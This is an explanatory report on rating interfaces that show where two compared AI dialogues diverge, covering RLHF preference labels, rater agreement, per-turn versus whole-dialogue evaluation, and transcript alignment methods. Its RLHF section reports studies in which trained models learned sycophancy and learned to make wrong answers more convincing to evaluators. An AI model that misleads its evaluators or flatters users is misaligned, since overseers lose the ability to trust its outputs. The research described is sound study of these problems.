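# Annotation interfaces that show raters where two compared dialogues differ

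## Comparing two conversations that begin the same way

Developers of AI assistants pay people to compare conversations. A rater reads two transcripts, the full written records of conversations between a user and an AI system, and marks the better one. The two items, called a preference pair, may be two replies to a single message or two conversations of many turns, where a turn is one message by the user or the assistant.

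The two transcripts often begin with identical turns, called the shared prefix. The first turn at which they differ is the divergence point, and everything in a transcript from that turn on is its branch. Reading the same opening twice is slow, so some rating interfaces, the screens on which raters read and choose, cut the repetition or mark where the texts differ.

In an invented example, two transcripts of a cooking assistant have 12 messages each, and the first 8 are identical. The assistant opens with a greeting. In message 2 the user asks for help with a birthday dinner and mentions that her child has a nut allergy. The next six messages cover the number of guests, the oven and the budget. The transcripts first differ at message 9, where the assistant proposes a dessert. Branch A offers an appealing recipe for a chocolate torte, with timings and a serving tip, but the torte contains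 ground almonds. Branch B offers a plain, nut-free sponge cake in a few flat sentences. In both branches the user then asks about baking tins, gets an answer and says thank you, and neither speaker mentions the allergy after message 2.

A rater who remembers message 2 picks B, but one who starts reading at message 9 sees a good recipe next to a dull one and probably picks A.

### From a rater's choice to a training signal

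Developers collect such choices because nobody can write a formula for what makes a reply good. Another reason, which Lambert gives in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate model, called the reward model, is trained on raters' comparisons to score the outputs they chose higher than the ones they didn't choose. Further training then pushes the assistant towards high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

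This process discards most of the information about a rater's hesitation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained an early assistant. The interface recorded how strongly the rater preferred one reply, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and counted each of the others equally, as a win for one side.

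The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the model puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose that raters who never saw message 2 prefer the almond torte seven times in ten. The score gap that fits their choices is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85 in favour of the torte. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training uses such scores. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(β·r) and rescales, where r is the output's score and β measures how strongly training favours higher scores. If the assistant suggested a nut recipe in 10% of such conversations before training, and all nut recipes have one score and all safe recipes another, that share rises to 21% with β = 1, 38% with β = 2 and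 59% with β = 3.

That calculation is a toy example. A real reward model fits many thousands of pairs at once, and correct labels on other allergy conversations could outweigh a few bad ones. Shapira and colleagues ran their experiments on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, but the theorem behind the multiplication holds for any behaviour that can be scored within fixed limits. Their prompt can also be a whole dialogue history, so the label "torte preferred" attaches to a conversation that includes the nut allergy, even though the raters never read about it. The problem seems obvious to me, but it can't be detected from the stored label.

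 The record holds the conversation and the name of the winner, with no note of which messages the rater had on screen.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how raters' errors affect training. They trained two models of 7 billion parameters, small by present standards, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the output, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points depending on the set-up, but correctness barely changed. Wrong answers became more convincing. When the reward model was fitted to human judgments of question-answering, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before RLHF. The evaluators judged single outputs, so these figures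 do not apply directly to comparisons of pairs. The reward for programs was also a stand-in for human judgment. A program earned it by passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly written simple tests.

Random errors tend to cancel over many labels, so they do less harm than errors that lean one way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about raters who work under stress. They offer it as a hypothesis, without data of their own, but the arithmetic applies to anything raters have in common, including a screen layout. If five raters judge independently and each picks the wrong branch 30% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 16% of the time. If a missing message misleads each of them 70% of the time, the majority is wrong 84% of the time, and adding more raters raises that figure.

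### Where shared openings come from

The simplest way to get two conversations that begin the same way is to branch a single chat. In Bai and colleagues' interface, a crowdworker wrote to the model, saw two possible replies at each of the model's turns, and continued with the one they chose. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons, and the two transcripts in each comparison differed only in the last reply.

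Continuing a conversation more than once from the same point produces longer branches. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) let a simulated coach and client talk until a chosen branching point. The coach model then produced several replies to the same history, the client model answered each of them, and the conversations continued. Replies at the same depth became preference pairs. A language model scored the replies, and each score included a discounted share of how well the later turns went. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) similarly generates several candidate replies to one history and simulates a set number of turns after each before an automatic evaluator compares them.

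In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026), the saved state contains the simulated user's internal state and the stream of random numbers as well as the text, so every continuation restarts from the same situation.

People have also rated branching conversations. For *InterMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) built trees of conversations in text and images, typically keeping one to three follow-up questions and two to four answers at each step. Crowdworkers rated individual turns and then whole conversations. The dataset has 32,459 sets of human preference annotations.

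In all but one of these kinds of comparison, the dialogues split at the assistant's reply. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) splits them at the user's message instead. Its system for testing customer-service agents saves a snapshot before each user turn, uses a language model to pick the user message whose change would most alter the agent's behaviour, generates three alternatives to that message, and resumes with the one least similar to the original. This is a good way to find failures, but a rater comparing two such transcripts would be comparing answers to different messages, and the agent could look worse in one branch only because the user was harder to deal with. The two cooking transcripts have the same user message just before the split, so comparing them is fairer.

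Nakash and colleagues also measured the share of tokens (the word pieces that language models process) that belonged to an identical opening in both conversations. For branches resumed from a snapshot, it was 34.8% in airline tasks, 42.5% in retail and 58.4% in telecom. For separate runs of the same task from the start, it was between 0.5% and 0.6% in all three. Independent runs often say much the same thing in slightly different words, so an interface has almost no identical text to collapse. The rater has to read both from the beginning, and one opening may be better than the other.

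A shared opening can settle which branch is better. In the cooking transcripts, B wins because of message 2, which is the same in both. There is still a decent argument for skipping the opening, since it cannot count in favour of either side.

### Agreement and accuracy

Experiments on rating often measure agreement, which is how often raters give the same label, and accuracy, which is how often they give the label that careful judges with all the evidence would give.

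Raw agreement flatters raters, because two people who choose at random will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Say two raters label 100 pairs and make the same choice on 80. Each picks the left-hand transcript half the time, so by chance they would match on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 of the pairs. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, and called this poor. If chance agreement was one half, kappa was about 0.26.

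Measuring agreement takes only a second rater, but measuring accuracy requires someone to establish the right answer. Wen and colleagues could use questions that three to five people had answered without a time limit, and programming problems that came with 34 tests on average. For a long conversation, the equivalent is an expert who reads every turn of both transcripts, which takes the time that a reading aid is meant to save. Some pairs have no right answer. Lambert gives an example in which he was asked to choose between two ChatGPT replies that say nearly the same thing. He also points out that the chosen reply only has to be better than the alternative, not correct.

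Raters can agree with one another and still be wrong, as when every rater misses message 2 and picks the torte. In Wen and colleagues' study, programming evaluators' judgments correlated more closely with one another (0.63) than with whether the program worked (0.49).

### Three kinds of reading aid

The two cooking transcripts contain 24 messages in total. An interface that shows the shared prefix once, with the two branches side by side below it, reduces this to 16 without omitting any content. Aids that do more than remove this repetition raise harder questions.

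One kind of interface shows only the branches, which are the messages after the two conversations diverge. The software finds the divergence point by matching the two texts. The rater reads 8 messages instead of 24 and does not see the shared opening, which includes message 2.

Another kind of interface leaves the text in place and uses marks to direct the rater's attention. A highlight marks words or turns. A flag, usually set by a model, marks a passage that may be faulty or important. Highlighting the differences between the two dessert recipes would colour almost every line, since the recipes have little in common. A flag on "ground almonds" that pointed back to the allergy in message 2 would give the rater enough to choose between the recipes, provided that the model setting the flags had noticed the allergy.

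The remaining kind shortens the earlier turns. It can collapse them by default and let the rater open them with a click. The interface in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which collects preferences between paired responses, similarly reveals information in steps as the rater completes each part of the task. A summary can also replace the earlier turns. In *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), annotators see a summary of the user's preferences so far and the latest exchange, and they label only that exchange. They are extracting what the user wants rather than comparing a pair, but the same layout would suit the cooking transcripts if the summary kept the allergy.

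There is little evidence on how these interfaces affect raters' judgments. Lambert calls the design of preference interfaces "more of an art than a science" and says that the effect of subtle changes is "not well-studied". For example, he says people may think a model is less intelligent if it answers too fast. An aid that saves raters two-thirds of the reading is a much larger change. It could make them more accurate, because they would focus on where the transcripts differ, or it could only make them faster and more likely to agree with each other.

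## Choosing a reply at every turn or judging the whole conversation

Raters who write the user's side of a conversation don't need to reread its opening. In Bai and colleagues' interface at Anthropic, crowdworkers wrote each user message themselves and then chose between two replies to it.

Lambert presents this as one of the earliest interfaces for collecting preference data. Anthropic had already shown the format in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), both for comparing models and for gathering feedback. Clark and Smith used a similar method the same year, evaluating story-generating models by offering writers paired suggestions.

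In Anthropic's version, the two replies could come from the same model or from different models. Raters normally chose the more helpful and honest reply, but when red-teaming (trying to draw out bad behaviour), they chose the more harmful one.

If the invented cooking chat had run this way, the rater would have typed message 2 and would know about the nut allergy without a reminder. Over the assistant's six turns, they would have read 12 candidate replies and made 6 choices. A rater comparing two separate 12-message chats reads 24 messages and makes one choice.

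A drawback of choosing a reply at every turn is that only one person took part in the conversation. To measure agreement, developers have to show the saved history to someone else, who may choose differently if part of it is missing. Anthropic judged its crowdworkers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, because it conjectured that people who wrote well would also choose well. It did not judge them by whether their choices matched anyone else's.

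Lambert also raises a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes the prompt should label the replies. A rater may favour the reply that agrees with what they just typed, and training would then reward sycophancy. Giving the two jobs to different people removes that risk but makes multi-turn collection impractical, because the conversation has to continue in real time.

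### Five ways to rate the same chatbots

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compares the per-turn choice with four other methods to find which best distinguishes two chatbots for a given amount of paid work.

In the per-turn pairwise method, a crowdworker chatted with a bot while playing an invented person described in two sentences. The worker's first message was always "Hi!", and each side spoke six times. At each of the bot's turns, the worker saw one reply from each of two models, in random order, picked one and wrote a short reason. The chat then continued from the chosen reply.

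In the whole-dialogue pairwise method, evaluators read two finished conversations, one with each model, and chose the better speaker. Smith and colleagues used it on chats between a worker and a model and on self-chats, in which a model talks to itself.

For the remaining two methods, a worker chatted with one model at a time, marked which replies were engaging, human-like or interesting, and rated the model from 1 to 5 at the end. The marks gave a per-turn score and the final rating gave a per-dialogue score.

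In the pairwise methods, workers judged in separate runs which option they preferred, which sounded more human, and which was more interesting. For preference, per-turn raters answered "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?", while readers of whole dialogues answered "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"

Every comparison was between BlenderBot3B, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, and one of three related models. The first was the same model without a rule that forced replies to be at least 20 tokens long. The second had 90 million parameters, and the third was trained on Reddit posts but had no further training on dialogue.

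For each pair of models and each question, the researchers kept an average of 231 per-turn choices, from about 38 conversations, and 324 whole-dialogue verdicts. Each worker could do at most one conversation for the same pair and question. The single-model methods gave an average of 411 turn ratings and 68 final ratings per model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that BlenderBot3B won on the preference question.

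| BlenderBot3B against | Per-turn pairs | Whole dialogues (human chats) | Whole dialogues (self-chats) | Single model, per turn | Single model, final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, no minimum length | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| 90-million-parameter version | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Version without dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

The per-turn method was best at exposing the model without dialogue training. Smith and colleagues suggest that a reply that makes little sense is more obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation than to someone reading it afterwards. Workers' written reasons fit this explanation, since words such as "follows" and "contradicts" were typical of those who chose BlenderBot3B. On the question of which speaker sounded more human, the per-turn method again gave 93%, while readers of whole human chats were close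 to chance at 54%.

The 93% is partly a result of the scoring method. Smith and colleagues left out the first turn and gave each conversation to the model that had won more turns, because this separated the models most sharply. The plain share of all choices was 80%, still well above 70%. Scoring by conversation also made the results less stable. In the comparison with the 90-million-parameter version, the win rate had a standard deviation of 24 points between 45-minute blocks of work, against 8 points for the plain share.

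In the length comparison, both pairwise methods did far better than the single-model ones. Seeing two replies side by side makes it easy to tell which is longer, and raters who chose the longer ones gave reasons such as "information" and "detailed". The longer replies were not necessarily better, though. Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot3B to be the better model and counted a method as sensitive if it gave that model a high win rate, but nobody established the right answer for any single pair. A method could therefore score well by amplifying a taste for long replies, and Lambert lists verbosity among the biases that preference data can pass on to a model. The table measures how well each method separates models, which could be quite different from accuracy in the sense of this report.

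The results for the smaller model are hard to interpret. The two models came out about equal under the per-turn method, and BlenderBot3B did slightly better under the others. With about 38 conversations, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the gap between 49% and 56% could easily be chance. On the first turn, BlenderBot3B won only 26% of the preference choices, apparently because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often than the small model.

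### What the methods cost

The per-turn method took 5.7 hours of paid work for each pair of models and each question, and the whole-dialogue method took 6.0. The single-model methods took 4.4 hours per model and covered all three questions in one sitting. Comparing three pairs on three questions therefore takes about 52 hours with per-turn choices and 54 with whole dialogues, while rating all four models individually takes about 18.

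Raters spent an average of about 89 seconds on each per-turn choice and 67 on each whole-dialogue verdict, although the second required reading two full conversations. Per-turn raters also had to write the user's messages, which takes time. But 67 seconds seems too short for careful reading. The two conversations had 24 messages in total, so a rater who read them all had under three seconds for each, including the time to choose and write a reason. The messages were short, but some raters probably skimmed.

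The closer two models are, the more verdicts it takes to separate them. Smith and colleagues used a two-sided binomial test at the 5% level for the pairwise methods. With a win rate of p, the number of verdicts needed is roughly

n = (0.98 / (p − 0.5))².

Distinguishing a 60% win rate from an even split takes about 96 verdicts, and a 55% win rate takes about 384. At 67 seconds each, 384 verdicts would take around 7 hours. Leaving out the first turn, the raw share of per-turn choices won against the smaller model was 52%. Distinguishing that from an even split would take about 2,400 choices, or at least 60 hours. This rough estimate is probably too low, because choices made within one conversation aren't independent.

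Evaluators can also reuse finished conversations in several comparisons. With N conversations from each of two models, they can judge up to N² different pairs, so 20 from each give 400. Smith and colleagues warn that such a small set may not represent how the models usually behave. Per-turn choices can't be reused this way, because each new pair of models needs new chats.

They also tried mixing the two kinds of verdict, with one per-turn choice for every five whole-dialogue verdicts on self-chats. The mixture reached 80% on length, keeping most of the whole-dialogue method's strength there. Against the model without dialogue training, it reached 69%, slightly above 66% but far below the per-turn result.

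These are old results on weak models, and current assistants rarely produce the kind of nonsense that gave the per-turn method its clearest advantage. The experiment found no clearly better method for the harder task of comparing two models of similar quality, which is closer to what developers face now. Smith and colleagues said a general rule would require evaluating many more model pairs.

### Scoring each round, then the whole dialogue

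Later work has collected both kinds of judgment on the same dialogues. For the *InterMT* dataset, Chen and colleagues employed 30 full-time annotators to judge conversations in text and images. The 52,600 dialogues started from 15,604 opening questions, and about 42% have five turns or more.

Annotators first scored each round (a user's question and its answer) from 0 to 3 on four criteria, including contextual coherence, which covers contradictions with anything earlier in the dialogue. They also decided which of two dialogues had the better round. Then they scored each complete dialogue on five other criteria, such as whether the assistant remembered the user's earlier requests and took the crucial steps in the right order. They also ranked the two complete dialogues. Reviewers sent back labels with low consistency, and the research team checked a fifth of the data by hand.

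Human agreement ranged from 82.8% to 86.3% on the criteria for single rounds and from 80.6% to 83.7% on those for whole dialogues. Writing down reasons and criticisms raised agreement by 4.6, 4.4 and 1.7 percentage points on the three criteria for which Chen and colleagues give figures with and without this step. They report an improvement of 5 to 10 points, which is more than their table supports.

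High agreement here may also reflect how the scores were spread. GPT-4o, one of several AI models the researchers tested as judges, gave the same score for contextual coherence as the humans did 79% of the time, but the correlation between its scores and theirs was only 0.28. This can happen when most answers get the same score, because a judge who nearly always gives that score will usually agree with the others. Human annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on this criterion, but if chance agreement were, say, 75%, kappa would be only 0.44.

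Chen and colleagues describe how judgments of single rounds can disagree with judgments of the whole dialogue. An assistant drifts from the user's original request, and each answer looks plausible and scores well on its own, but by the end the style has changed and key steps are missing. A rater who compares only the latest answers could approve every round of such a conversation.

The researchers also trained judge models on two kinds of preference pair. In a prefix pair, the model sees a shared history z and learns to score the better next reply above the worse one:

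r(better reply, z) > r(worse reply, z).

In a chain pair, two complete conversations start from the same question x₁, and the model learns

r(better conversation, x₁) > r(worse conversation, x₁).

The per-turn interface produces prefix pairs, and a comparison of whole dialogues produces chain pairs. Turn-level preferences were easier to model, but judge models trained on whole-dialogue preferences transferred better to single turns than the reverse. Chen and colleagues explain that people's overall preferences are more stable, while preferences about one turn depend on the moment. This evidence is indirect because it comes from trained models. A count of how often the winner on individual turns lost the whole-dialogue comparison would be more useful to someone designing an interface.

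### Where a choice leads

Suppose that in the cooking chat, just after the user mentions the allergy, one candidate reply asks whether the child also reacts to traces of nuts. The other makes a friendly remark about birthdays and asks how many guests are coming. A rater could reasonably prefer the second. The conversation would then continue only from that reply, so nobody would find out whether the first would have led to a safe cake six messages later.

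Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, built preference pairs that account for later turns in two tasks, emotional support and persuading people to give to charity. A search program generated three replies at a time, let a simulated user answer, and continued the conversations for up to 25 turns for emotional support and 15 for persuasion. An emotional support conversation counted as a success if the simulated user had expressed all their troubles by the end. In the charity task, the reward was the size of the donation, up to $2.

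The program passed these results back up the tree, so each reply's score reflected how often conversations that included it had ended well. It then paired a higher-scoring reply with a lower-scoring reply to the same history. On screen, such a pair would look just like one from Anthropic's interface, but its label depends on later turns, which someone rating a single reply never sees.

Such a label can still be wrong. A small language model simulated the user, and a simple text search determined whether the conversation had gone well, so two replies with different scores may sometimes have been equally good.

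The per-turn method also misses some faults because it adds the winning reply to the history at each turn, and the winners come from both models. Suppose one model wins 80% of the time, independently at each turn. By the sixth turn, the chance that it wrote all five earlier replies is 0.8⁵, or 33%. In the other two-thirds of conversations, it is continuing a history that the other model partly wrote. The weaker model almost never continues a history it wrote alone. A habit such as repeating itself or contradicting its own advice will therefore show up less than it would in a conversation that one model held alone. Smith and colleagues name repetition and contradiction as faults that only appear over many turns, and say that whole-conversation judgments capture overall quality better.

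A verdict on the whole conversation can still give too much weight to its end. In the single-model chats, Smith and colleagues found that workers' marks for later turns predicted their final rating more strongly than marks for earlier turns, possibly because of recency bias. A rater with this bias would be swayed by the pleasant closing exchange about baking tins and could give little weight to an allergy mentioned in message 2.

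Researchers still compare whole dialogues. In *EthicMind* (2026), a study of emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, annotators saw pairs of anonymous multi-turn dialogues from different systems, shown in random order. They chose the one they preferred overall or marked a tie, and the majority vote of several annotators became the label. This method lets several people judge the same pair with the same evidence, which a live per-turn choice does not.

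### One turn in focus beside the transcript

Some current software shows the rater one turn at a time and keeps the rest of the conversation available. One example is *Multi-Turn Evaluation*, a template in the paid versions of the annotation tool Label Studio. It handles one conversation at a time, so it is closest to Smith and colleagues' single-model methods. The left column of its screen lists the full transcript, with a dot beside each assistant turn to mark whether the rater has scored it. The middle column shows only the selected assistant turn and the user message just before it, and the right column has the scoring forms.

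For each turn, the rater scores accuracy, helpfulness, safety, and format and tone from 1 to 5, and can flag the turn as a hallucination (an invented claim), unsafe or off-topic. The rater can also select words in the reply and mark them as evidence, a claim or a correction. No model sets the flags or highlights in this template. A separate form covers the whole conversation, with scores for goal completion, technical correctness, honesty and following instructions. The software calculates an overall verdict from those four scores.

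For branch A of the cooking chat, the focused column would show the torte recipe and the user message before it. The rater would have to look for message 2 in the left column. That is easy enough with 12 messages, but the template's sample conversation has 40 turns. None of the four per-turn criteria covers whether a reply fits what the user said earlier. A rater who remembers the allergy could mark the almonds down under safety. Otherwise, the rater would most likely record the problem under the instructions criterion on the whole-conversation form, which covers whether the assistant followed constraints. By then the rater may already have given the recipe full marks for helpfulness.

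The saved result lists the scores, flags and notes for each turn, and whether the rater marked it done. Like a stored preference label, it does not record which earlier turns the rater read before deciding.

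## Finding where two transcripts part

An interface that shows only the branches must first locate the point where they begin. If both transcripts continue one saved chat, the program that branched it can store the turn number. Without that record, software has to find the point by comparing the texts.

It looks for the longest common prefix, the longest stretch, counted from the start, that two sequences share. If the transcripts are a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …, the length of the prefix is the largest k for which

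a₁ = b₁, a₂ = b₂, …, aₖ = bₖ,

and the divergence point is turn k + 1. In the nut-allergy example, the software compares the two greetings, then the two copies of message 2, and so on. Messages 1 to 8 match. Message 9 contains a torte recipe in one transcript and a sponge recipe in the other, so the comparison stops with k = 8. The thank-you in message 12 may be word for word the same in both branches, but it comes after the split and so isn't part of the prefix.

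The comparison should work on whole turns and check the speaker as well as the text. If both dessert messages begin "For a birthday I'd suggest a", a character-by-character comparison splits them mid-sentence, and the rater reads branches that begin with "chocolate torte" and "plain sponge". When one transcript ends where the other continues, its branch is empty, and the screen needs to show that the conversation stopped there.

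To work out the reading time saved, suppose every message in the cooking chat has 100 words and the rater reads 240 words a minute.

| What the rater reads | Messages | Words | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both transcripts in full | 24 | 2,400 | 10.0 |
| Shared prefix once, then both branches | 16 | 1,600 | 6.7 |
| Branches alone | 8 | 800 | 3.3 |

Each step down the table saves 800 words, but only the second removes text that the rater can't read elsewhere on the screen.

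If two transcripts are equally long and their common prefix makes up a fraction s of each, showing the prefix once cuts the reading by s/2, and showing only the branches cuts it by s. For the customer-service branches that Nakash and colleagues resumed from snapshots, showing the prefix once would cut the reading by roughly 17% in airline tasks and 29% in telecom tasks.

### Identical turns that fail to match

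Trivial differences can make exact comparison fail. If the software stores each message with its send time, and the greeting was sent at 14:02 in one transcript and 14:07 in the other, message 1 doesn't match. Then k is 0, and the interface presents all 2,400 words as branches. A stray space at the end of the greeting has the same effect.

The usual fix is normalisation. The software compares simplified copies of the turns, for example with every clock time replaced by a placeholder and every run of spaces by a single space. The rater still reads the original text.

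Agent traces need more masking because they contain tool output. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, re-ran the recorded commands of coding agents and checked that each command reproduced its original output. Their 26 rules, which they settled in trial runs before the first real one, masked timestamps, durations, temporary file paths, memory addresses and similar values. Even so, only 70 of 94 runs matched throughout. The others printed values that really do change each time, and a single mismatch excluded a run.

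More aggressive rules would have matched more runs, but they can also erase real differences. Masking durations makes sense in a program's output, where the exact time in "finished in 0.41 seconds" doesn't matter, but in a recipe the same rule would treat "bake for 25 minutes" and "bake for 55 minutes" as identical. Shen and colleagues masked a value only where its context showed what it was. This caution seems right for a rating interface, because a missed match gives the rater some extra reading, while a false match hides something that could decide the comparison.

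Normalisation doesn't help when two turns express the same thing in different words. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) asked a deployed assistant 739 questions, ten times each. The assistant searches product documentation and then writes an answer. On average, the 45 pairs of answers to each question scored 0.90 out of 1 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, but only 0.49 out of 1 on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording. An exact comparison would report a difference in almost every pair.

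Gupta and colleagues therefore compared the assistant's search queries by similarity. Each query becomes a list of word counts, and the similarity of two lists u and v is the cosine

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the words occur in the same proportions and 0 when the queries share no words. If the least similar pair of matched queries scored below 0.40, they counted the searches as different.

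This method would treat the dangerous dessert and the safe one in the cooking chat as the same. "Chocolate torte with almonds" and "chocolate torte without almonds" share three of their four words, so their cosine is 3/4 = 0.75, well above the threshold. Gupta and colleagues did not test other thresholds, and they warn that their figures may depend on the ones they chose. Although the average BERTScore was 0.90, a language model that judged all 33,255 pairs found that the two answers were not equivalent in 8,092 of them, or 24%.

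### Pairing turns after the split

After the divergence point, the simplest layout puts message 10 of one branch beside message 10 of the other. This works for the cooking transcripts because both users go on to ask about baking tins. But users often respond differently to different replies. Someone who has just read a torte recipe may ask how to cut neat slices, a question with no counterpart in the sponge conversation.

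If the user in branch B asks whether the sponge will keep overnight and gets an answer before asking about tins, branch B has six messages. Pairing by position then puts branch A's tin question beside branch B's overnight question, and every later message is out of step by two.

Subsequence alignment fixes this. A common subsequence is a series of items that appears in both sequences in the same order, possibly with other items in between, and the longest common subsequence (LCS) is the longest such series. Programs that show the changes between two versions of a file use the same idea. To find the LCS, the software fills in a table. L(i, j) is the length of the longest match between the first i messages of branch A and the first j of branch B:

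L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1 if the two messages match, and otherwise the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1).

Values outside the table are 0. Here each message appears as a short label, and two messages match if they have the same label.

| Branch A ↓ / Branch B → | Dessert | Overnight? | Overnight answer | Tins? | Tins answer | Thanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dessert | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
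| Tins? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tins answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Thanks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The bottom-right cell gives the length of the LCS, which is 4. Tracing back from there shows which messages match. All four of branch A's messages match a message in branch B, and branch B's two messages about keeping the cake overnight are unmatched. An interface could leave a gap beside those two in branch A and line up the rest.

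Filling in the table takes little compute, since two 40-turn transcripts need only 1,600 cells. Assigning the labels is harder. The two messages labeled "Dessert" match here because both propose a dessert, although the desserts differ and one is unsafe. Software that required identical text would probably match only the thank-you.

LCS also can't handle reordering, because matched items must keep their order. If branch A covers tins and then candles while branch B covers candles and then tins, only one of the two topics can match. The other appears as an addition in each branch, although both users got the same advice.

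*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by comparing the states that agents reach. Its benchmark for web-browsing agents, WebStep, has ten purpose-built websites that record which page the agent is on and which facts it has uncovered. A successful run and a failed run of the same task line up wherever they reach the same recorded state, however the agent got there. The "bifurcation point" is the last state they share before they separate, so it comes one step before the divergence point. For most of the agents, the next action in a failed run was often to open the wrong item's page. The method works only because the researchers built the websites to record these states, and a chat about a birthday dinner has no such record.

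### CONVERGE and 2,500 coding runs

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceProbe, which compares how coding agents work as well as whether they succeed. Its CONVERGE module aligns the agents' traces using LCS. In one example, two agents get the same pass/fail score for fixing the same bug, although one took 10 steps and the other took 49, with repeated failures.

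TraceProbe converts every step into one of nine kinds of action, such as a file read, a file write, a search or a command. Each action gets a target, usually a file or a query, and a label for its effect, such as "survived" for an edit that remained in the final code or "reverted" for one that the agent later overwrote. CONVERGE then aligns a run with a reference run of the same task. Two actions can match only if their kinds, targets and effects are compatible. File paths are relative to the project's top folder, so the same file matches even if the agents worked in different folders. Successful effects can match one another, but a failed action can match only another failed action.

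In an invented example, a reference run reads dates.py, edits it and runs the tests. The other run reads dates.py, searches the documentation, edits dates.py, overwrites that edit with a new one and runs the tests. The reads, final edits and test runs match. The search and the overwritten edit are unmatched and next to each other, so they form one divergence span, Shu and colleagues' term for a contiguous block of unmatched or reordered actions.

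CONVERGE then checks each span for faults. If the run overwrites an edit within three steps and the reference run did not, that counts as a rapid rewrite. CONVERGE also measures the share of reads and searches outside the files that the official fix changed. It uses these checks to grade how well the run matches the reference in which files it chooses, how stable its edits are and how it finishes. Fixed rules set the grades without a language model, so the same pair always gets the same result.

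Shu and colleagues collected 2,500 runs by giving 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports in Python projects, to five combinations of agent software and model. They compared failed runs with successful runs of the same task. The table shows how often the failed run departed from the successful one. The last column shows whether the two runs changed the same function, which could be checked for only some pairs.

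| Set-ups compared | Tasks | Choice of files | Stability of edits | Finishing | Choice of function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and OpenCode, both with Opus 4.6 | 52 | 38.5% | 15.4% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Codex and OpenCode, both with GPT-5.4 | 101 | 95.0% | 37.6% | 57.4% | 42.6% |
| OpenCode with Opus 4.6 and with GPT-5.4 | 92 | 71.7% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 17.0% |
| OpenCode with Opus 4.6 and with GLM-5 | 73 | 39.7% | 38.4% | 39.7% | 20.0% |
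| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 and with GLM-5 | 101 | 79.2% | 43.6% | 51.5% | 19.2% |

The 95% is not a strong clue to why runs fail, because the two GPT-5.4 set-ups explore in different ways whether or not a run fails. When Shu and colleagues compared them over a wider set of tasks, without selecting for failure, 93% of the comparisons also differed in their choice of files. With Opus 4.6, the corresponding figure was 18.6%, so the 38.5% among failures may be related to failure. Shu and colleagues conclude that the choice of files is too coarse to separate success from failure, and that the choice of function and the way a run finishes are more useful.

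In the median case, the first difference in function came about 20 steps before the end of the failed run. The paper presents this as early enough to guide an inspection. Starting there would not shorten the reading much, because the median run lasted between 14 and 33 steps depending on the set-up, although failed runs tended to be longer.

The grades also depend on the reference run. Replacing it with the shortest successful run of the same task changed the grade for choice of files in 0.69% of comparisons, for finishing in 8.7% and for stability of edits in 22.1%. A preference pair has no agreed reference, since the rater has to decide which transcript is better. An interface could use the alignment, which has the same length whichever transcript goes first, but it would have to drop the grades. Shu and colleagues had no human-validated labels to check the grades against, and did not test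 whether the output helps people who inspect runs.

### Looking for the difference that mattered

CONVERGE lists every departure from the reference run, including harmless ones. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model look for the earliest difference that affected the outcome. They mainly wanted to collect better training data for coding agents, and were looking for points where a different action would be worth trying.

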